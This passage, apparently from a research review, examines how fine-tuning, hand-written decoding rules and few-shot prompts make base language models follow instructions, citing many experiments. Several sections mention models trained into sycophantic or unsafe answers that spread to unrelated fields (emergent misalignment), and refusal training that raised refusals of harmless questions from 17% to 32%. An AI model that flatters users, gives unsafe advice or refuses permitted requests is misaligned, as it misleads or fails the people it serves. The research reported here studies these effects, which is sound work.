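After a request, a base model may already rank the right answer above the wrong ones but give another request a higher probability than any answer. In that case, fine-tuning only has to make answers in general more probable.

Suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor g(y) that depends on the response but not on the instruction x. The tuned model's probabilities are then

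q(y | x) = p(y | x) g(y) / Z(x)

where p is the base model's probability and Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) g(y) over all possible texts. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For two responses a and b to the same instruction, Z(x) cancels out:

q(a | x) / q(b | x) = [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] × [g(a) / g(b)]

If fine-tuning multiplies the probabilities of two well-formed answers, a and b, by the same factor, their ratio stays the same as in the base model. A right answer that was more likely than a wrong one therefore stays more likely, and both become more likely relative to text that is not an answer.

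Bayes' rule shows why response tuning might produce such a factor. Under the rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(y) × p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability that the instruction before response y was x. Response tuning trains only p(y). If it changes p(y) to r(y) and leaves p(x | y) unchanged, the result is the formula above with g(y) = r(y) / p(y).

As an illustration with invented numbers, take the request for a tiramisu recipe and three possible continuations. Fine-tuning makes well-formed answers a million times more probable, before the division by Z(x), and does nothing for other text:

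| Continuation | Base probability | Factor g | Product | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right recipe | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 1 | 98% |
| A well-formed recipe for soup | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 1% |
| Another question | 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

Before fine-tuning, the other question has 99.99% of the probability among the three. Afterwards the right recipe has 98%, although nothing in the training linked tiramisu recipes to requests for tiramisu. This happens only if the factor is large enough. At 10,000, the recipe and the other question would be equally probable, and at 1,000 the recipe would get only 9%. A steady change in the probabilities can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly.

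The illustration leaves out how many wrong answers there are. A thousand well-formed wrong answers with a base probability of 10⁻⁸ each would together be ten times as probable as the right recipe, and the recipe's share would fall to 9%. But there are also many good ways to write a tiramisu recipe. The response-ranking test compares one right response with one wrong one, so it can't show which group has more total probability. Its results are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

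### Where real training departs from the formula

No actual training method multiplies probabilities by a factor that is blind to the instruction. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how one training step on an instruction and its response changes the probability of a different response to a different instruction. To a close approximation, the change in log-probability is a product of three terms:

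- the gap between the model's prediction and the training response
- a measure of how similar the two examples are to the model, computed from its gradients
- a term that depends on the model's current probabilities for the second example

The similarity term depends on the instruction and the response together, whereas g(y) depends on the response alone.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability it gives to 4 when the image is a 9, because the two digits look alike. In a language model, training on one response likewise raises the probability of similar responses. They suggest this is why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

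This could undo the result in the tiramisu example. If the training data contained the soup recipe, its factor might become a hundred times larger than the tiramisu recipe's, making the two recipes equally probable. Response tuning can only work if the model learns what good answers have in common faster than it memorises particular ones. LIMA's variety helps the model do this, but going through the same thousand responses many times, as Hewitt and colleagues did, encourages memorisation.

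Measurements of ordinary instruction tuning seem at first to contradict the formula. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2025) compared several models' probabilities before and after training on Tülu 2, a large mixture of instruction datasets. The average log-probability per token of the correct responses hardly changed, except in Mistral-7B, while the prompts became less probable.

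But a millionfold increase would be hard to see in such an average, because over a 200-token response it amounts to about 7% per token. The fall in the probability of prompts could have the same effect, because only the ratio between the factors matters. If fine-tuning did not change the probability of either recipe but made the other question a million times less probable, the right recipe would again have a probability of 98%. However, Chatterjee and colleagues measured the prompts on their own, not as continuations of another request.

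### Human ratings on newer base models

Hewitt and colleagues tested two fairly weak base models and relied on an LLM judge. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested response tuning on four stronger models and had people rate the answers. They also removed the user tag from the training data, so each example was just the assistant tag and a response.

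The responses came from Alpaca (52,000 examples, in a version with GPT-4's answers), Dolly (15,000 examples written by people) and LIMA. Three undergraduates judged whether the answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions were acceptable. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 other instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality, clarity, depth and engagement. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Acceptable, with instructions (%) | Acceptable, responses only (%) | GPT-4 rating, with instructions | GPT-4 rating, responses only |
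|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 99 | 97 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Dolly | 96 | 87 | 3.54 | 3.39 |
| LIMA | 93 | 87 | 3.88 | 3.70 |

The raters accepted only 5% of the untuned model's answers, and GPT-4 gave those answers an average score of 2.12. The human ratings make it unlikely that response tuning's success is just an artefact of how LLM judges score.

The choice of responses mattered more than the presence of instructions. Removing the instructions lowered GPT-4's ratings of the models by 0.15 to 0.22 points, but its ratings for Alpaca and Dolly differed by more than 0.6 points. Both the raters and GPT-4 judged the model trained on Alpaca's responses alone to be better than the models trained on Dolly or LIMA with instructions. This agrees with the web-text experiment, where changing the text's author had a large effect even without instructions. The three datasets also differ in size, so GPT-4's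 writing may not be the only reason for Alpaca's lead.

Removing the instructions from training hurts performance more when a request has several precise requirements. InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 such requests, splits each one into separate requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on Alpaca with instructions, 69% after training on the responses alone, and 36% before fine-tuning.

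In one example, the request was for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The instruction-tuned model did this correctly. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions and keywords, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The base model's mapping seems good enough to find the right subject and kind of answer, while training with instructions makes the model more exact. The models trained on continuation data had a similar weakness, scoring high with LLM judges but low on IFEval.

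An and colleagues also argue that larger models have more of this ability. Averaged over the three datasets, raters accepted 90% of the answers from response-tuned Gemma-2-9B and 84% of those from Gemma-2-2B. The larger model also beat its instruction-tuned counterpart slightly more often (40.0% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the smaller model). But the larger model's instruction-tuned counterparts were better too. Removing the instructions lowered the acceptance rate by 6 to 7 percentage points at both sizes, so the larger model depended on the instructions about as much as the smaller one. Gemma-2-9B was also pretrained on four times as much text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

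### Refusals without dangerous requests

Most good answers name their subject, so a response-tuned model could often answer well by matching topics. Refusals are a harder test because a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information or assistance" fits almost any dangerous request. The model has to determine from the request alone whether the refusal applies.

An and colleagues took 1,000 responses from each dataset and added up to 500 refusals, again without the requests that had prompted them. Each refusal gave a reason, such as the need to avoid harm to others. They then tested the models on four sets of dangerous requests. These are the average refusal rates when the other responses came from Alpaca:

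| Base model | Responses only, no refusals (%) | Responses only, 500 refusals (%) | With instructions, 500 refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 88 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 62 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 49 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 45 | 90 |

All four models learned to refuse more often, but only Gemma-2-9B came close to the refusal rate of its instruction-tuned version. The results also depended on the dataset. When trained on LIMA's responses, Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% of the dangerous requests, compared with 77% for its instruction-tuned version.

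The models still distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones. One of the test sets also contains harmless questions worded like the dangerous ones. Gemma-2-9B, trained on Alpaca's responses with 500 refusals, refused 91% of the dangerous questions in this set and 32% of the harmless ones. Matching alarming words would not produce such a large difference. But adding refusals to the training data did raise the refusal rate on harmless questions, from 17% to 32%. This fits the reweighting formula, in which a larger factor for refusals makes them more probable after every request and changes the outcome most where they were already fairly likely under the base model.

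A base model could have learned when to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. An and colleagues therefore repeated the test with OLMo-7B. After response tuning, the model refused 68% of the requests in one of the sets, compared with 97% after instruction tuning. On AlpacaEval, the response-tuned version won 37% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one. They also report that putting a few sample responses in the prompt has a similar effect on a base model without any training.

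### News rewritten in an assistant's style

The responses in all these experiments were answers to something. In an appendix, An and colleagues replaced them with text that nobody had written as an answer, which makes this experiment the nearest relative of training on continuation data. They sampled 1,000 passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles from the web. GPT-4o selected part of each article, removed clutter such as headings and disclaimers, and adjusted the tone to "a friendly and conversational assistant style". The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the results. GPT-4 rated its answers as follows, on the same 800 instructions as before:

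| Training text | Helpfulness | Factuality | Clarity | Depth | Engagement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 2.64 | 2.52 | 1.67 | 1.77 | 2.12 |
| Rewritten news | 3.20 | 3.75 | 4.11 | 2.47 | 3.20 | 3.35 |
| Dolly's responses | 3.40 | 3.83 | 4.25 | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.39 |
| LIMA's responses | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.37 | 3.03 | 3.43 | 3.70 |

An and colleagues report an overall score of 3.24 for the rewritten news, but the five ratings average 3.35. A thousand news passages thus produced more than three quarters as much improvement as LIMA's responses. They were also almost as effective as Dolly's 15,000 answers, which people wrote specifically to train assistants.

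The passages shown in the paper are short paragraphs, one about a sculpture in Edinburgh and one about a survey of companies' social media rules. Neither addresses the reader, answers a question, or sounds much like a chatbot. Yet when asked how to make a classic French omelette, the tuned model explained the steps correctly in one compact paragraph. Its knowledge of omelettes must have come from pretraining, but the compact paragraph resembles the fine-tuning data. Other models would probably have written a numbered list.

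This is good evidence that the fine-tuning text can supply little more than a response format. GPT-4o took its facts from the articles, so it mainly affected which facts appeared, how tidily they were written and in what tone. In the web-text experiment, GPT-4 Turbo also determined the content of each continuation.

But the experiment has no control trained on the original passages, so it is unclear how much GPT-4o's rewriting contributed. Training on 1,000 short human-written passages might also have taught the model to write something brief and then stop. This is less likely because untouched articles failed in the web-text experiment, but those were the remainders of whole articles, with no assistant tag before them. GPT-4o also had explicit instructions to write like an assistant, which GPT-4 Turbo did not, so the result can't show whether a teacher passes on an assistant's habits without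 being asked.

In another appendix, An and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite the answers in the three datasets to make them clearer, better organised and friendlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the old and new versions and compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval. With Dolly, the model trained on the rewritten answers won 66% of the time when trained without instructions and 69% when trained with them. With LIMA, it won 63% of the time in both cases. The rewriting made little difference for Alpaca, whose answers GPT-4 had already written.

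Better prose therefore raised the scores about as much without instructions as with them. Some of the improvement could be in content, because the rewriting model saw the user's request along with the old answer and could correct the answer. The judge may also prefer the style of chat models.

### Damaged instructions

Earlier work had suggested that models make little use of the instructions they see in training. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on hundreds of language tasks. Each task normally came with a description and examples. They cut the description down to a list of permitted answers for classification tasks and removed it for free-text tasks. The resulting models did almost as well on new tasks as models trained with the full descriptions. Training with examples that had wrong answers also did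 little harm, as long as there were no more than 50 training items per task.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with random guessing. The untuned T5 got 12.8% of classification items exactly right. Training on one item per task raised this to 43%, but picking a permitted answer at random scored 42.6%. The model had mainly learned to give one of the permitted answers, which it did 97% of the time, up from 27%.

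This is an extreme case of learning a response format, and it doesn't carry over directly to open questions. Random guessing works when there are two or three possible answers, but it would almost never produce a tiramisu recipe when someone asks for one, so it cannot explain why people accepted most of the answers from response-tuned models. LLaMA-7B, a larger model, lost about three points when Kung and Peng simplified the descriptions, so it benefited somewhat from the full ones.

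Kung and Peng also found that a model can depend heavily on clear task descriptions in use, even if it didn't need many of them in training. When they gave the simplified descriptions to Alpaca-7B, which had already been trained on ordinary instructions, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions in about 123,000 training examples by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They tested four base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6 when every training instruction was damaged and 78.1 when none were. In a separate run with all the words of each instruction in random order, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.0 on GSM8K's word problems, compared with 56.0 after training on intact instructions.

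These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.8 on the same word problems, so this test barely distinguishes instruction-tuned models from untuned ones. As in the web-text experiment, the test prompts included worked examples that showed the model what to do. The damage also left most instructions understandable and did not affect the accompanying material, such as a paragraph to be shortened. The model could often infer the task from that paragraph and the shorter version in the response.

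Chatterjee and colleagues tried the reverse of response tuning. They calculated the loss only on the prompts, so the model learned to predict instructions but not answers. This improved IFEval scores in many cases, even with LIMA's small set of prompts. With Tülu 2, it also improved scores on all their other benchmarks except AlpacaEval. In ordinary instruction tuning, IFEval scores also benefited from more weight on the prompts and less on the answers than AlpacaEval scores did.

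Answers never affect the loss when a model trains only on prompts, so these gains cannot come from learning a response format or how instructions map to responses. The model may have become better at processing instructions, as Chatterjee and colleagues propose, or just more used to the prompts' layout. Either way, it must have relied on pretraining for the answers, and the lack of improvement on AlpacaEval suggests it still had not learned to present them well.

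## Training on one narrow task

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on a single task at a time to test whether response tuning works by showing a base model what good answers look like. If it does, training on the wrong kind of answer should fail. A model trained only on poems, for example, might respond to a request for a recipe with a poem or with nonsense.

They used five datasets:

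- Code: 374 short requests for Python functions, each with the code
- Maths: 1,000 school word problems with worked solutions
- Poetry: 571 well-known poems, each after "Write a poem called" and the title
- Recipes: 1,000 recipes, each after "Recipe for" and the name of the dish
- Chess: 1,000 games written out move by move, each after the two players' ratings

The chat template was the same as in their other experiments. These are the AlpacaEval win rates against the same base model tuned on LIMA's instructions and responses, corrected for length:

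| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B (%) | OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Maths | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poetry | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.1 points. Every dataset except chess made both models much better at general requests. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and then listed states with explanations, such as Georgia after King George II. These models answer the question, but not always well. Another of them claimed that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent.

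The win rates are for the number of passes through each dataset, out of the 5 to 20 that Hewitt and colleagues tried, that gave the best answers to a separate set of general requests. For the code dataset, that range is only about 30 to 120 updates. Someone who wanted a good poetry model would instead choose the amount of training by the quality of the poems, and might end up with a model that is worse at everything else.

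### Where the training style shows up

Hewitt and colleagues then looked at when the maths-tuned model writes like its training data. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. They measured how similar each LIMA instruction was to the maths problems, and how much closer the model's response was to the maths solutions than to LIMA's responses.

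When a request closely resembled a school maths problem, the model wrote in the style of the dataset, including its unusual double angle brackets around calculations. It gave ordinary answers to most other requests. In Hewitt's blog post, for example, a request for tiramisu mostly yields a normal-looking recipe.

Part of this pattern would appear even without training on maths, since answers to maths problems resemble each other. The double angle brackets are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to use them unless it learned them from this dataset.

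One trace of the training did appear almost everywhere. Each solution in the dataset ends with four hashes and the final number, and the tuned model often ended its answers to unrelated requests in the same way, for example by writing "####1" after a recipe. This ending is useless outside maths, but it suggests that the model had learned to finish its answers and had picked up this way of finishing along with it, because in training the hashes and the number always came just before the end-of-text token.

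### What the model still needs to learn about answers

Models fine-tuned on poems or maths solutions could still write biographies and recipes, even though their training examples show little about how to write either. The layout and register of a recipe must have come from pretraining. These results rule out the strong version of the view that fine-tuning teaches the distribution of good answers.

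The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim, because the narrow datasets still have a lot in common with ordinary instruction tuning. A model could learn from a thousand maths problems that the text after the user tag asks for something, and that the text after the assistant tag provides it and then stops, none of which is specific to maths. In this respect the experiment is weaker evidence than response tuning, which removed the requests.

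The right distribution of answers also improves quality. Response tuning, which trains on answers without their requests, gave win rates of about 43% for both models when it used LIMA's varied answers. The best narrow dataset, maths problems with their solutions, gave 23.7% and 30.3%.

The reweighting formula from the previous section can accommodate these results if fine-tuning raises the probability of finished answers in general as well as that of the trained task. Suppose that training on poems makes any finished answer a million times more probable, and poems a further thousand times. With invented probabilities for three continuations of the request for a tiramisu recipe, this gives:

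| Continuation | Base probability | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right recipe | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 1 |
| A poem about tiramisu | 10⁻¹² | 10⁹ | 0.001 |
| Another question | 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 |

The recipe gets about 99% of the probability among the three, although training favoured poems. The base model gave a poem such a low probability after this request that multiplying it by a thousand still left it unlikely. After a request for a poem, a poem would already be the base model's most likely response, and the same factor would make it even more likely.

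This explanation relies on the base model already linking requests to answers. Narrow data seem not to be enough when a model has to learn to follow instructions from the training data. *Only-IF* (2024) trained models to decide whether a given rule was relevant and to apply it. With a million training examples in total, models that saw fewer than 300 different instructions consistently failed on new ones, while those that saw more than 1,000 succeeded. Each of Hewitt and colleagues' datasets arguably contains only one instruction with different details filled in. If fine-tuning had to build the link between requests and answers from nothing, training on a thousand maths problems should have produced a model that could only do maths.

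### Why chess fails

The chess-tuned models answered almost every request with a chess game. Given a question about the names of US states, the model began its response with 1. e4 e5, a common opening. Hewitt and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that this is partly because the beginnings of chess games are highly predictable (they have very low entropy).

The idea is plausible. If most games in the training data begin with one of a few moves, the model can learn to give those moves a combined probability near 1, whatever the user has written. Once it has written them, the most probable continuation is another move. The formula's factor for chess games would be large enough to outweigh the base model's probabilities. A game with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁵ after the tiramisu request would still become more probable than the recipe if its factor were 10²⁰ times the recipe's.

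But a predictable beginning can't be the whole explanation, because the recipes also all began the same way, with a hyphen. Little except chess can follow "1. e4", but a hyphen can introduce a list of anything, so the recipe-tuned model could start as it had in training and still answer the question.

Another possible reason is that the players' ratings are of little use for predicting their moves. Training on the other four tasks rewards a model for using the request, since a maths solution depends on the problem and a recipe depends on the dish, whereas training on chess rewards it for ignoring the input and writing a typical game. Removing the opening moves could separate the two explanations, because the games would then start in many different ways but still depend little on the ratings.

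### When one habit takes over

Code is another exception, like chess. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful output makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered only with code. The model then answered every question with code, even questions unrelated to programming, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task to test it.

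This is hard to reconcile with the 16.9% that Llama-2-7B achieved after training on Python. But Betley and colleagues used 16 times as many examples, and their base model specialises in code, so it was probably more likely to reply with code even before this training. They also had no reason to choose the amount of training that gave the best general answers. The instruction-tuned version of their model could still answer ordinary questions in words after the same training. A little narrow training may therefore be enough to bring out a base model's ability to answer requests, and further narrow training may easily override it.

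Narrow training can also change how an instruction-tuned model answers prompts unrelated to the task. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three such models on 9,600 questions with short answers about either biomedicine or engineering. On IFEval's prompts, the median response shrank from 190 words to 20, and accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on average. One prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words, and the tuned model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

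The training mainly damaged the form of the model's answers. The tuned model's response still fit the subject and purpose of the request, but it was no longer a letter or in lowercase. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU hardly changed, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of asking the model to write one.

Shi and colleagues could prevent most of this by also training the model to stay close to its original predictions on other text. Its IFEval score fell by only about 3 points when that text was the model's own answers to general instructions, and by 14 points when the model had written the text without any request or chat template. Text without instructions can therefore preserve much of a model's ability to follow them, although this model had already learned to do so.

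### How far a trained habit spreads

"####1" and very short answers spread from the maths problems to other requests, but double angle brackets did not. This is probably because any answer can be short or end with a number, while only an answer with calculations has anything to put in the brackets. If so, a pattern spreads to requests where it fits what the model would have written anyway.

Other kinds of behaviour also differ in how far they spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five instruction-tuned models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and tested them in others. If p is the share of answers that show the trained behaviour, they found that

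Φ⁻¹(p outside the field) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p inside the field)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For any given pair of fields, the values of α and β were roughly the same across models and training settings. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training field as inside it. Unsafe advice spread less, and less still when the researchers trained only the last three layers. For example, β from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three.

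So the spread is gradual and fairly regular. A model doesn't simply revert to its old behaviour when a request lies outside its training, although the tiramisu recipe might suggest that it does.

Training on one narrow task can change how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activations of 33 narrowly tuned models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web pages. Adding the average difference to a model's activations as it wrote made its output resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, with this difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

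Such a difference is the same push whatever the input, much like a factor that doesn't depend on the instruction. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the difference. GPT-4 Turbo's continuations in the web-text experiment covered many subjects, so any constant push they produced would almost certainly have been towards something else they had in common rather than towards a topic.

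### What the base model predicts

If narrow fine-tuning brings out behaviour that is already there, the base model's behaviour should help predict the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this for harmful answers in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They scored a pretrained model's answers to a range of questions, then compared those scores with the scores of its instruction-tuned version after narrow training on harmful or low-quality data. The correlation across questions averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores.

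As with the response-ranking test, the model's internal representations were more informative than what it wrote. Using only its activations on each question before the narrow training, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in the later scores. When a test question's activations had been similar to those of the training questions beforehand, they also shifted in a more similar way, which parallels the maths-tuned model's response to maths-like requests.

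But the later scores come from models that had been instruction-tuned in between, so this is only indirect evidence about base models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten base models directly on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples at a time, and tested them on mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data under the base model:

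perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

Low perplexity means that the base model already found the text probable. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains, whereas similarity in content between the training data and the test barely predicted gains (a correlation of 0.11, not statistically significant). We would expect this if fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already has, since a model can learn little from text it already finds probable. However, low perplexity may also be a sign of clean, conventional writing, which could help for other reasons.

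Harada and colleagues also found that training on requests with answers does not always help. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks that includes trivia and reading comprehension, lowered scores on most of the tests. Like the maths problems, its examples have a request, an answer and an ending, but many of the answers are only a few words long. A base model trained on them may learn to stop before producing a useful answer.

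## Making a base model answer without training it

Even narrow datasets might teach a base model something about requests in general, so Hewitt and colleagues also tried a method that uses no training examples and doesn't change the weights. They wrote three simple rules by hand and combined them with Llama-2-7B's predictions. With these rules, the model answered requests about as well as it did after training on maths problems.

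### Three hand-written rules

The rules act as a second, very crude language model. At every token, its probabilities multiply those of the base model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is all the text so far, and Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rule gives some tokens a score. If a token's scores add up to s, the formula multiplies its probability by eˢ before dividing by Z(x). A score of 1 makes a token 2.7 times as probable relative to a token without a score, and a score of −4 makes it 55 times less probable.

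- Ending: the end-of-text token has a score of 15 × length / 250, where length is the number of tokens in the response so far. The score is 3 after 50 tokens and 6 after 100, which means factors of 20 and 403.
- Fixed changes: fifteen tokens have the same score at every step. Eight of them lose between 3 and 6 points, including "I", "We", "What", "should" and the brackets and bars from the chat template's tags. The other seven, which are the exclamation mark and tokens for lists, headings and line breaks, gain 1 point.
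- Repetition: every token that the response already contains loses 1.5 points, a factor of 0.22.

"I", "We" and "should" are on the list because the base model tended to use them when it wrongly declined to answer. The published code also applies the repetition penalty to the words of the request, which isn't mentioned in the paper's description. The penalty on those words makes it harder for the model to write a variation on the request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake".

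Suppose the model has written 100 tokens of a tiramisu recipe and has just finished the last step. With invented probabilities for four possible next tokens, the rules have this effect:

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Factor | Product | Share among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", the start of a reader's comment | 0.6 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.004 | 1% |
| "Beat", already used in the recipe | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.067 | 12% |
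| "Serve", a new word | 0.099 | 0 | 1 | 0.099 | 17% |
| End of text | 0.001 | 6 | 403 | 0.403 | 70% |

The rules make the model stop where it would otherwise go on to invent a comment. If the recipe were only 25 tokens long, the end-of-text token would have a factor of 4.5 and a share of about 3%, and the model would continue with "Serve".

### How much each rule contributes

These are the AlpacaEval win rates against Llama-2-7B tuned on LIMA's instructions and responses:

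| Rules applied to Llama-2-7B | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| All three | 24.4 |
| All but the rising end-of-text score | 10.4 |
| All but the repetition penalty | 14.3 |
| All but the fixed changes | 16.3 |

The three rules together gain 22 points, but the losses from removing each one separately add up to 32, so the rules must depend on one another. For example, stopping early helps little if the model has repeated itself for the first hundred tokens.

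The rules contain no facts and no example answers, so the connection between the model's answers and the requests must come from pretraining. This is cleaner evidence for elicitation than response tuning, where the training responses could teach the model something about their subjects. The rules mostly supply response format, which includes an ending, less repetition and a little layout. They resemble the reweighting that could explain response tuning, except that they act on single tokens instead of whole responses.

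But the answers were often coherent without being good. When asked how US states got their names, the model described the country's size and population and its first European settlers. When asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, it listed shows. Both answers have the right subject but miss the question, and the response-ranking test would not detect this weakness. Hewitt and colleagues print these two answers and a third, an explanation of kickball, which is the only one they consider really good. They add that they did not select the examples and that many other answers were more reasonable.

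The researchers also chose the rules and their weights by hand, using a validation set of 56 instructions that they wrote partly themselves and partly with GPT-4. The rules are simple, but people who knew what a good answer looks like had to find them. The researchers tested the rules only on Llama-2-7B, and they could not rule out that its developers had put instruction data into its pretraining.

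### Where base and tuned models choose different words

Earlier work gave some reason to think a small change might be enough. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

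The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, 5 to 8% of the tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were the base model's first choices. The tuned and base models differed less as an answer went on.

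This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the percentages make the difference look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, a disagreement rate of 22.3% means the base model would have chosen another token in about 45 places, and any of those choices could have changed the rest of the answer. The comparison doesn't capture this effect because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text, not its own. Hewitt and colleagues draw a related analogy to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated. Their three rules suggest that, for language models, a useful part of the correction is simple.

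### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour with a prompt, which they called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample requests with answers. The requests are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession lawfully, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last request politely declines to explain. The other two answers greet the user, give a numbered list and end with a closing remark or an offer of more help.

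GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of Llama-2-7B's answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Headings for the query and the answer only | 3.05 | 162 |
| A few plainly written examples | 3.32 | 87 |
| Examples similar to the request, from a collection of 800,000 | 3.98 | 157 |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 200 |

Meta's chat version of the model scored 4.10. Using the same three examples for every request helped more than choosing examples similar to each request, so the examples' style seems to have mattered more than their subject. But URIAL also produced the longest answers, which may have raised its rating.

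With stronger base models, URIAL did even better. It scored 4.57 with Mistral-7B and 4.72 with Llama-2-70B, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the official tuned versions. Asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered yes, while the tuned version answered no. Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning can make a model forget things, but say it may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

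### Prompts that contain only answers

The sample requests in URIAL could show a model how to link a request to its answer, so An and colleagues removed them, as they had in response tuning. Their prompt has three answers and a refusal, followed by the user's request. With Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it scored about as well as the full URIAL prompt on every criterion, including safety, and much better than headings alone. The opening description still mentions that users ask queries, so the model gets slightly more help than in response tuning.

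Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, varied URIAL's examples more thoroughly. These are the scores on the first questions of MT-Bench:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three requests without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without requests | 6.94 | 6.83 |
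| Three requests with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| The same three, with the answers swapped around | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Three requests with answers to a different kind of request | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Examples with only answers worked almost as well as complete request-answer pairs, but mismatched pairs worked worse than no examples. The models' output must therefore depend on how the requests and answers in the prompt fit together. If an example pairs a request with the wrong answer, the models seem to repeat the mismatch when they answer the user's request. If an example has no request, they fall back on the mapping from requests to answers learned in pretraining, which is usually good enough.

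Complete pairs had a larger advantage with six examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with pairs and 6.98 with answers only, so correct pairs seem to add something beyond a response format. But Zhao and colleagues had chosen the three additional examples because they raised MT-Bench scores when shown as pairs, so the comparison unfairly favors pairs.

### How much depends on the decoding settings

The most surprising result in that table is in the first row, where an untuned model without examples scored more than 6 out of 10. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how the model chose its tokens. MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by subject, so some answers involve random choices, and it does not penalise repetition. URIAL's evaluation always used the most probable token and mildly penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 in one test, compared with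 7.00 with URIAL. Changing the temperature affected the untuned model a great deal and the official tuned version very little.

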